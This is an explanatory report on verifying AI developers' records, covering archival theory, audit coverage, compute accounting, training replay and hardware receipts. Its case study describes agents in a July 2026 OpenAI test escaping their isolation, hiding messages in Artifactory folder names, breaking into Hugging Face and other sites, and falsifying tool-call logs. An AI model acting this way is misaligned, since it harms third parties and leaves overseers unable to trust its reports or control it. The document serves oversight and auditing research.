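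The Australian theorist Frank Upward argued against the idea of a transfer point on different grounds, first with Sue McKemmish in *Somewhere Beyond Custody* (1994) and then in articles on what he called the records continuum. In the traditional life cycle, a record passes from active use to storage and finally to an archive. Upward's model has four dimensions (create, capture, organise and pluralise, which means making records available to society), and a record can exist in all of them at once. On this view, people who care about evidence must control how an organisation makes and captures records from the beginning, and where the records are later stored matters much less.

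Duranti replied in *Archives as a Place* (1996) with the Roman idea of an archive as a public place with its own jurisdiction. Once a document crossed the threshold, others could trust it because its creators no longer controlled it. When creators no longer need the records of their own conduct, those records may even threaten them. Rules can't replace the threshold if the creator applies them. The forgeries that people deposited in ancient archives are a problem for this argument, because they crossed the threshold too.

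Bearman's practical argument applies well to AI developers' logs. The scheduler's entries may be in one data centre, the loss measurements in another and the deployment logs in several countries, while cloud providers and customers hold partial copies. Moving all these records would be slow and would create another place from which users' conversations and model weights could be stolen. Upward's argument also applies, because a custodian can't recover an entry that the logging code never wrote.

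The postcustodial proposals relied on someone with authority over the records' creator. A national archive can inspect a government department because both belong to the same state. No archive has authority over a private developer, and regulators have so far set few rules for its logs. If the records stay with the developer and nobody outside can check them, "control" means only the developer's own control, which outsiders had reason to doubt.

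Distributed logs support Duranti's position on trust, although much less has to pass into outside custody than Duranti supposed in 1996. Most of the logs can stay where they are if their fingerprints go to several outsiders every hour. The developer should deposit full copies of the records most likely to matter in a dispute outside the company, so that it can't destroy the only copy. These records include the scheduler's entries, the signed run file and the log of safety exceptions. For the example run, the scheduler's entries and the run file would probably fit on a memory stick.

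## Coverage: finding what was never recorded

A neutral custodian can preserve every log file it receives and still hold an incomplete history, because the developer's software may never have recorded some events. Financial auditors check separately whether the recorded events happened (occurrence) and whether the company recorded every event of the relevant kind (completeness). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* takes this distinction from ISA 315, an international auditing standard. Diplomatics already uses "complete" for a single record that has all its parts, so "coverage" is a clearer name here for the auditors' completeness.

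Diplomatics helps mostly with occurrence. It examines a document's form, persons, dates and links, so it can't be applied to a document that was never made. Some of its tools can still reveal gaps. If a register numbers every run, a missing number 17 is obvious, as the missing serial numbers were in the Canadian army's logs. A release decision that mentions an evaluation report implies that the report once existed. But these tools only work if other records refer to the missing one or their numbering shows a gap. If an engineer starts a training run outside the scheduler, the run never gets a number, and the records of the other runs show no gap.

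### Claims that records can settle

Developers often make claims about coverage in passing, for example that their system logs every action an agent takes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable when somebody has fixed four things before reaching a verdict:

- the policy that the actions must follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
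- the rule for deciding the verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition, whatever the logs contain. The chapter's main example, invented for teaching, starts with a firm's statement that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditable version is that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person approved the recipient and the exact attachment beforehand. The auditor needs three logs, each written by a different system: the agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

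The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish even one violation. If the violation is a missing approval, the approval server's log must be complete for the period, since otherwise the approval may have existed and been lost. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that each email followed the policy. Otherwise, the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

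In the example, the agent's log is signed and its hash chain is intact, but it lists three emails while the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No approval exists for the fourth email, but the auditor can't call it a violation by the agent without knowing who sent it. Another email does contradict the claim, because the approval server's complete log shows that it issued no approval, even though the agent's chat window recorded a user clicking to confirm the email.

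A developer's statement that it trained no model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP last year needs the same preparation. The policy would have to specify how to count FLOP and when to add related jobs together. The scope would be every chip the company owned or rented that year. The records might include the scheduler's entries, cloud invoices and electricity bills. One run above the limit would contradict the statement, but supporting it requires evidence about every chip, including those the company says were idle.

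### Why a sealed log cannot prove coverage

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no amount of sealing can supply the missing evidence. The proof assumes that the audited party writes and signs its own log and may leave actions out. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the team running the gateway, record accurately what passes through their systems. A decision rule is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Applied to the emails, the argument runs as follows:

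1. Suppose that in March the agent sent three emails, each with a valid approval. The log lists all three, and the claim is true.
2. Now suppose instead that the agent also sent a fourth email without approval, and that the log omits it. The claim is false.
3. The log is the same in both cases. So are its signatures, its hash chain and any chain value that the firm deposited with an outsider.
4. A rule that reads only these things has to return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
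5. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable".

The proof also makes the generous assumption that the audited party never records actions it did not take. The result does not depend on this assumption, because the log would be even weaker evidence if the party could invent entries as well as omit them.

Telling the two cases apart requires a record that would differ between them, such as the email gateway's. Even that record is sufficient only if no email can bypass the gateway. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* presents its conditions as necessary rather than sufficient, and does not test its method on real systems.

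### An experiment with 28 false records

The chapter does cite an experiment on this point. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agent harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and usually write the log as well. The researchers took aider, a harness for programming tasks, added a hash chain to its record and made it keep that record falsely while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had not produced.

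They also kept a second log, or ledger, outside the harness. All traffic between the harness and the model passed through a program that copied each request and reply. The ledger also listed every process that started and every file that changed. After each run, software compared the ledger with the record. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the record was an invention or an alteration.

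The harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 runs, as expected from the proof, because each false record was already false when the harness sealed it. Comparison with the ledger exposed false records in all 28, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers knew in advance what was false, and they call this their easiest test.

In a harder test, the researchers fixed every comparison rule before collecting the records, which came from 84 runs with another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set of records, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. They reduced the 37 to one by adding exceptions after reading the records, so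 the later test is the better guide to false alarms.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for checking a record against a second log. Dai and colleagues gave AI models pairs of records, one genuine and one with a single change, and showed each record in a separate session. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones as altered. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. When the researchers asked two models directly whether aider's records were faithful, neither could distinguish records with a missing reply from faithful ones.

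The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one left tool calls out of the records of 19 of 28 runs with the third company's model, though each record looked complete and orderly. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

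A ledger of messages can still contain false information that the harness gave the model. In 14 runs, the researchers had a harness change any failing test result to a passing one before either the model or the record received it. Tests failed in 11 of those runs. The copied messages contained the false result, but the ledger's list of processes included the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether it succeeded, and this showed the failure in all 11. An outsider who wants to check an agent's statement that all tests passed therefore needs a record of what ran, as well as of what the model read and wrote.

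Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To check their own ledger in the experiment, they obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched. An outsider examining an AI developer may have no such independent copy, because a developer that runs an agent on its own model may control the harness, the ledger and the provider's copy. The second writer then has to be a system or organization at the other end of the agent's actions, such as a customer's mail gateway, a bank that receives the agent's payment orders or a website it visits.

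### Accounting for every chip-hour

A training run usually has no customer or bank as a counterparty, but it does need chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use this fact to design a method of checking agreements. They adapted it from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a state's declarations about its nuclear material are correct and whether they are complete, the same two questions an auditor asks. For AI, a state or company would declare what its chips did, and an inspector would check that the declared work took place, that no known chips did undeclared work, and that there are no hidden chips.

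The second check is called compute accounting. The inspector calculates how much work the known chips could have done, subtracts the declared work and asks whether the remainder is large enough to conceal a violation. Take a data centre with 20,000 chips over 30 days:

- Capacity: 20,000 × 24 × 30 = 14.4 million chip-hours
- Declared uses: 13.9 million chip-hours
- Gap: 0.5 million chip-hours, or about 3.5% of capacity

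If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the gap could hide this much computation:

500,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 7% of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and less than 1% of the 10²⁶ operations that California's Senate Bill 53 uses to define a frontier model. But it is more than seven times the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat as one indication that a model is general-purpose. The same gap could therefore be harmless under one rule but large enough to hide a whole regulated model under another.

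The length of the gap and the size of the company also matter. If 0.5 million chip-hours went missing every month, they would add up to 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 months. A company with 280,000 chips and the same 3.5% gap would reach that total in one month. Baker and colleagues write that frontier development was already near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so an inspector of the largest companies would need the percentage gap to be much smaller.

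Missing hours can have innocent explanations. Chips break, engineers take machines out of service, and jobs wait for data. An electricity meter on each server can help distinguish these from hidden work, because a chip that is switched off draws no power.

### Errors larger than the gap

The calculation treats the declared 13.9 million chip-hours as correct, but a developer could overstate the hours a job took and use the surplus for something else. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how many hours the declared work needed, or how much work the chips actually did.

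The first is to assume that the developer worked efficiently. An inspector calculates how many operations the declared jobs required and divides by the best speed the chips could realistically have reached. The result depends heavily on utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1% to around 90%. In the example, suppose the peak is 10¹⁵ operations per second and the developer reports 40% utilisation. If a better program could have reached 44%, the declared work would have needed only 12.6 million chip-hours. The unexplained remainder would then grow from 0.5 to almost 1.8 million chip-hours, enough for about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an error of four percentage points in utilisation adds more hours than were missing at first.

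An inspector could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but the energy needed for each operation varies with the type of work, the temperature and the cooling system. Programs also repeat some calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of such repetition. The extra operations are legitimate in this case, but if inspectors accepted the explanation without checking it, a developer could use it to hide a large run.

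The third option compares power use or data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared job. Nobody yet knows how well this would work against a company that tried to imitate that pattern. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurements suit rules under which a small undeclared fraction of computation would not matter much. Such measurements would suit a rule about very large runs better than one that depends on whether a total was 9.8 or 10.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

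Compute accounting also misses chips the inspector doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest finding these by following chips from the factory to their destruction and inspecting a random sample of them. A national regulator could start with the sales records of chip makers and cloud companies, which the AI developer doesn't control.

### Repeating parts of a training run

An inspector can check that declared training took place by repeating some of it. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run, with the data, settings and code needed to get from each to the next. The inspector chooses pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random, trains from the first of each pair and compares the result with the second. The developer should deposit the fingerprints of all the checkpoints before learning which pairs the inspector will choose, so that it can't alter them afterwards.

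Random choice makes a small sample powerful. If 1% of the segments are false, each check has a 99% chance of missing them, and the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Rarer falsehoods are harder to find. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 checks. The formula also assumes that every check on a false segment detects the falsehood. If half of those checks fail, the original 95% chance falls to 78%.

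The cost of these checks depends on how many segments the developer divided the run into. With one checkpoint an hour, the 30-day example run has 720 segments, and checking 300 of them would mean repeating about 40% of the training. For 300 checks to cost 1% of the run, or about $144,000 at the earlier prices, the run would need 30,000 segments, with a checkpoint roughly every 90 seconds. At 600 gigabytes each for the weights alone, these checkpoints would fill 18,000 terabytes and cost $360,000 a month to store at the $20 per terabyte assumed before. The regulator and the developer would have to agree on a compromise before the run, since the developer can't save more checkpoints afterward.

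A successful repetition shows that the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. This is strong evidence that the declared training occurred, but a developer might be able to construct a plausible series of checkpoints without doing all the work. Baker and colleagues list further tests to make this harder. For instance, an inspector can require the starting point and data order to be verifiably random, or check whether each checkpoint has memorised the examples it was supposedly trained on most recently. These tests have had limited experimental study, and nobody has proved that they rule out every forgery.

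Repetition also cannot reveal a run that the developer never declared. It helps with coverage only when combined with compute accounting. If the inspector has confirmed that declared jobs used 13.9 million of the 14.4 million chip-hours, undeclared runs can have used at most the remaining 0.5 million.

Similar sampling could test the coverage of a deployment log. An auditor could open ordinary customer accounts, send 300 requests at random times and later ask the developer for the matching entries. If the log had lost 1% of requests at random, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of noticing. The test is cheap and needs no access to the developer's systems, but it works only if the developer can't recognise the test accounts. It also wouldn't detect the omission of just one kind of event, such as safety filter failures, unless some of the test requests caused that event.

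### Training that does not repeat exactly

An inspector who repeats a segment honestly may still get a slightly different checkpoint. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting from the left, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips divide large sums among many processors, and the order of addition can vary from run to run, so small differences accumulate over thousands of training steps.

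Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that a matching hash identifies a checkpoint file but doesn't show whether the declared procedure produced it. An outsider can often check how ordinary software was produced by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes. Retraining a model, however, would probably produce a different hash even if everyone had been honest.

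Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that trained models "cannot" be reproduced bit for bit is true of ordinary practice but too strong as a general rule. Baker and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. A developer can design its system to fix the order of calculations, though it may lose some speed, and the inspector would need matching hardware.

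Otherwise, the inspector has to accept results that are close enough. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments, random variation between honest runs was small compared with the signs of a false declaration. However, Liu and Tsai's work on compressed models showed that a tolerance wide enough for honest differences can also admit a targeted change. To set the tolerance, an inspector could rerun a few undisputed segments several times on the same chips and measure how much the results vary. Shorter segments would also help, since the differences have less time to grow.

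Exact repetition is easier when a finished model answers questions, because its weights do not change. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of varying output and a fairly simple remedy for each. For example, the developer can record the random numbers used to choose words and keep together the requests that the chips processed as a group. It can also run the model with whole numbers, which computers add exactly. An inspector could then rerun a random sample of requests from a deployment log and confirm that the stated model gave the stated answers.

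The developer would have to store users' conversations for this, which may conflict with promises to delete them. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for only a few days when nothing looks wrong, or letting large customers store their own. They estimate that storing the data for a month costs about 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model, so cost is not the obstacle.

### Receipts signed by the hardware

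A chip could also record its own computations. Baker and colleagues describe "workload certificates", signed statements that a certain model came from certain code and data, or that a certain answer came from a certain model. The hardware would sign them with an internal key that the developer can't read.

Signed certificates alone would not solve the problem of coverage, because a company could throw some away. Baker and colleagues propose several ways to expose this. Each chip could count the certificates it issues and keep the count in storage that nobody can reset. An inspector who received 98 certificates from a chip with a count of 100 would then ask for the other two. Each certificate could also state the computing time it covers, and these times would have to add up to the chip's total operating time. Or the chip could restrict its own functions until somebody outside the company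 confirmed that its latest certificates had arrived.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting the AI chip and a second processor together in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor would see all data and instructions going to and from the chip. Processors on different machines could combine their information and sign a statement, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model's design. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the key used to sign these statements. The whole design would be open to inspection.

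In the terms of diplomatics, this changes the writer of the record. The designers of the second processor, rather than the developer's own engineers, would decide what each entry contains, and the regulator or treaty partner can vet those designers. It also brings the record much closer to the event, since no employee handles the figures in between.

Hardware receipts would still miss some facts. Petrie and colleagues note that a device can't detect what people do with a result. If a model searches a computer system for weaknesses, the calculation is the same whether somebody intends to repair them or exploit them. A device therefore couldn't confirm the "purpose" column of a compute account where two purposes involve the same kind of computation. Receipts also cover only chips that have the hardware to produce them.

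The larger difficulty is security. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best, and doubt that those in current and next-generation AI chips would withstand attack by a determined state. Flaws in a chip's design are hard to correct after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. This is one reason they also consider separate devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips.

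### What inspectors could use now

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each main method would take to design and put into practice. A "high" rating means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of everything needed to repeat each training run | High | Under 1 year |
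| Information from people, including interviews and whistleblowers | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of training runs | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Protected areas of a chip that run only approved code | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Tamper-proof hardware of the kind Petrie and colleagues propose | Medium | 2–5 years |

These figures assume a political effort comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. They date from November 2024, but the time since then counts towards them only if somebody has been doing the work. Petrie and colleagues likewise expect that strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years, and that early versions might have to compromise on both.

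The estimate for compute accounting looks optimistic beside the others. An inspector has to confirm the declared jobs before subtracting them from capacity, and one of the main ways to do this, repeating parts of the training, may take up to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need another method, such as reading the code on the developer's premises. Scher and Thiergart say that more access can often make up for less technology. The need for such access is a serious obstacle between rival states, which would not want each other's inspectors to see their most valuable software. A national regulator with legal powers of inspection, or an evaluator already working inside a company, could use these methods much sooner.

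The register in the first row needs the fewest new methods, but the developer writes it. Without an outside count of chip-hours, it is only a better-organised version of the log the outsider already had reason to question. A cloud provider's bills can supply that count for rented chips, but the regulator would probably have to install meters in a developer's own data centre.

Employees are the other source available immediately. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and a hidden training run would need engineers to operate it, managers to approve it and data-centre staff to keep the machines running. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees compare the company's declarations, in private meetings, with what they know of their own work. An engineer who spent March on a run missing from the register could notice the gap right away, without knowing whether the run broke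 any rule. The company would have to send many employees to these meetings so that it couldn't tell who had reported something. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well this would work against an organisation that divided the work into small parts and chose loyal staff.

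## A test case: the records of the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The models worked as agents in an environment that OpenAI had designed to keep them apart from one another and off the internet, and some of their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, looking for anything that would help them pass the tests. About 1,200 agents used their improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its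 agents were involved and announced this the next day.

### What the records were and who wrote them

The transcripts are the fullest records. Each covers one agent's run and contains the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The model wrote the reasoning and the calls, and OpenAI's test software should have recorded the true results. The transcripts resemble deployment logs, although the models were being tested and were not serving customers.

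The agents made the message board, which OpenAI had not planned, by writing messages into folder names in Artifactory, a program the company ran to supply them with software packages. Under Duranti and Thibodeau's definition, these messages were not OpenAI's records at first, because nobody at the company had set them aside for action or reference. They arguably became records on July 20, when OpenAI copied about 20 million files and folders from the part of Artifactory that held them. About 1.2 million of these were message entries, which METR pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

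The third kind of record was alerts from a security monitoring tool. OpenAI acknowledges several early signs in a technical report published on August 26, the same day as METR's. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27 an alert led responders to the board, but the on-call staff advised that the tests did not have to stop. Another alert followed an outage in early July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise what the board meant.

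OpenAI therefore had much of the evidence before the attack, but it wasn't routinely monitoring the agents' reasoning in tests like these. It estimates that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, months before the company's agreements with embedded evaluators. OpenAI set the period they could study, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. By OpenAI's own account, agents posted their first message on an earlier board on May 12, before that period began, and gained control of a machine in OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19, after it ended.

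The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The agreement excluded the questions of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how competently OpenAI had investigated it, and whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not question the research model behind most of the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

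OpenAI also chose the first transcripts. By the second visit the investigators had about 285, which the company had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this selection left out, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

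For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely agent. It concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it, because many lacked some of the agent's actions.

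In diplomatic terms, METR was using the archival bond to test coverage. Each message should have had a matching action in some transcript, so a message without one exposed a gap. But "well over 95%" is slightly too strong a claim for a sample of this size. If 4% of messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of 100 would still contain one such message or none about 9% of the time. The method also can't detect an agent that never used the board. METR found that agents had exchanged some messages and files elsewhere, including on outside services, though it thought these were a small minority.

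### Dates and names

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget. The investigators looked for places where an agent had seen the current time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

They tested this by hiding known times and predicting them from the others. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. That is accurate enough for most of the story, but not for establishing which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart.

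The two reports also give different times for the start of the main board, but both are probably right because they date different acts, as with the dates in Ficker's charters. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 UTC on July 8, whereas METR dates the first message to about 23:00. METR also says the agent had discovered how to create folders about seven hours before it wrote to anyone, so OpenAI probably counted a test entry as the first message.

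Names were less reliable than dates. The agents made up their own names on the board, and one adopted most of the name of the agent whose work it took over. The investigators at first thought this name referred to a phase of a project. Another agent found messages that it did not remember sending. A reset had erased that part of its run from its transcript, so the board held the only trace of those actions.

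### False, missing and redacted entries

METR found that agents had falsified some tool-call records in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to recognise. But its automated search missed some known examples, and a more skilful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

OpenAI's report appears to contradict this. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but states that no attempt it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found the false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it, and believed those transcripts were the real ones. OpenAI's monitors may have read a different log, or OpenAI may have been describing other attempts. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference. If a separate,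 unaffected log exists, OpenAI could settle the matter by comparing it with the 96 transcripts.

A second apparent conflict concerns the earlier message board. OpenAI told METR that it switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on July 6, which erased all the messages on that board. OpenAI's technical report says it took the old copy offline on July 5 and "preserved its storage". Both statements can be true if the new copy started empty while the old messages survived on the stored disks. OpenAI quotes the message from May 12, so some evidence of the board survived, either on the disks or in transcripts. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch and no board activity between June 26 and July 6.

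The later board also has an integrity problem. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory on July 13, but OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. Some agents may therefore have been able to change or delete messages for a week. METR saw agents try but none succeed, and it considered a significant alteration unlikely, but it had no transcripts from the later part of that week. If OpenAI had sent an outsider a fingerprint of the board's contents every day, investigators could have checked the earlier messages against those fingerprints.

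Most of what readers know about the transcripts has also passed through an AI model. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case it summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have detected any. A model from another company would at least have had no part in the attack.

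OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how the research model was trained. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. Readers cannot check the effect of the redactions or of this concern, because the transcripts stayed with OpenAI.

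### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Hugging Face had its own evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company used to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face analysed the log with an open-weight model on its own machines because commercial AI models refused to process the attack data. The log was never in OpenAI's custody, and Hugging Face wrote its account before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI.

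This log was independent of OpenAI but not necessarily of the agents, which had gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. Hugging Face also could not tell from the log which model was behind the attack, though it knew that an autonomous system had carried it out.

The two companies linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face by comparing records. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also seen the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The July 16 disclosure had not listed the stolen credentials, so OpenAI could not have copied them from there. This match is stronger evidence than anything in OpenAI's files alone.

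Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported in September that independent researchers had identified further sites where agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" had acted without permission. The security firm Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours searching public data for activity between March and September. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, describe agents gaining access to staging environments, which are private test versions of websites, and probing sites including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, gives the firm's total as 55 websites and notes that most of the data was public.

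Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. One surviving trace is a wiki page from June 21, where a user called "ResearchHelperY" asked for Australian prescription statistics. An administrator later deleted the page, but another website has a copy. The copy is good evidence that somebody posted the request, but the username alone does not connect it with OpenAI. Only OpenAI's transcripts could show which agent, if any, wrote it.

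### The states' demands

In August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 US states demanded that OpenAI preserve records. California sued the company on November 16, alleging unreported incidents and obstruction, among other things.

A preservation demand covers only the records that still exist when it arrives. By August, OpenAI had replaced Artifactory once, erased and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and begun rebuilding the affected systems. These are normal ways to stop an intrusion, but they can destroy evidence unless someone copies the disks first. The demand also leaves the records with OpenAI, which is now a defendant.

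An allegation of unreported incidents is a claim about coverage. California could support its case with one genuine internal record of an incident that OpenAI was legally required to report but did not. The state has the burden of proof, so OpenAI would not normally have to prove in court that no such incident occurred. OpenAI also could not prove this from its own logs alone. The websites and services that the agents contacted may therefore have the most useful records for both sides.

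### How the records score

The table scores the main records on the report's six tests. The scores are judgements about how far an outsider could rely on each record.

| Test | Message board | Transcripts | OpenAI's technical report | Hugging Face's log | Public traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Good for what agents told each other, poor for whether it was true | Fair, with some false tool results | Fair, since the company is answerable for it | Good, unless agents interfered with the logging | Poor, because only fragments survive |
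| Identity | Poor, with self-chosen names | Good for the model, fair for times | Good | Good for actions, poor for the attacker | Poor, with pseudonyms |
| Integrity | Uncertain after July 13 | Fair, with some parts lost | Good since publication | Probable, but no outside check published | Mixed, with some pages deleted |
| Ordinary course | No, the agents improvised it | Yes, but nobody routinely monitored them | No, OpenAI prepared it for outside readers | Partly, since staff compiled it from routine security data | Partly, since websites keep pages and logs for their own use |
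| Custody | OpenAI alone | OpenAI alone | Public | Hugging Face, a victim independent of OpenAI | Many unrelated keepers |
| Coverage | At least 95% of messages sent through Artifactory, by OpenAI's estimate | A bit over 90% of board activity, July 7–13 | Selected events, April 20 to July 20 | Hugging Face's systems only | Unknown |

A record's value also depends on the question it is used to answer. Hugging Face's log is the best evidence of what happened on its systems, but it contains almost no evidence of why. For that, an outsider needs the transcripts, and people who have read them do not fully agree. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tests, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. A test of authenticity cannot settle this, because both accept that the transcripts are largely genuine and disagree about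 what they mean.

### When the recorded system can write to its log

In Duranti's model, the writer of a record is a person. An agent's transcript has more than one source, because the AI model produces the reasoning and tool calls while other software records the results. If the agent can influence what that software records, it can supply both a statement and the apparent confirmation of it.

A transcript with a false result can still pass the tests of authenticity. OpenAI's software produced it, nobody changed it afterwards, and the company could truthfully attest that it was unredacted. The transcript is unreliable because the result was already false when the software recorded it. A hash chain would not have exposed the false result, as Dai and colleagues' experiment showed.

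Scholars developed diplomatics partly to catch forgers, so one could object that dishonest writers are nothing new. Some of the old methods still work. For example, an investigator can compare a result with the command that supposedly produced it.

The methods for preventing false records transfer less well to AI agents, because they depend on Duranti's competent author. An agent has no legal duty to be accurate, a court can't punish it, and its run may end within days. Responsibility for preventing false records therefore has to fall on the people who decide what an agent can access. For each kind of log, a developer could name an officer who confirms before a test that the agents can't write to it and who files the evidence.

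The agents also had a motive that ordinary logging software lacks. They had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the motive came only from the agents' expectation of one. The engine driver in *Palmer v. Hoffman* likewise made his report knowing that others might use it to judge his conduct.

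The more a developer uses transcripts to grade its models, the more reason a model that seeks high grades has to falsify them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise AI systems through their logs. The evidence so far supports a narrower concern. OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers as well as automated graders, and METR also found only a few examples. A developer could reduce the incentive by keeping at least one log that never affects a model's score, though the model would have to believe that the log has no effect.

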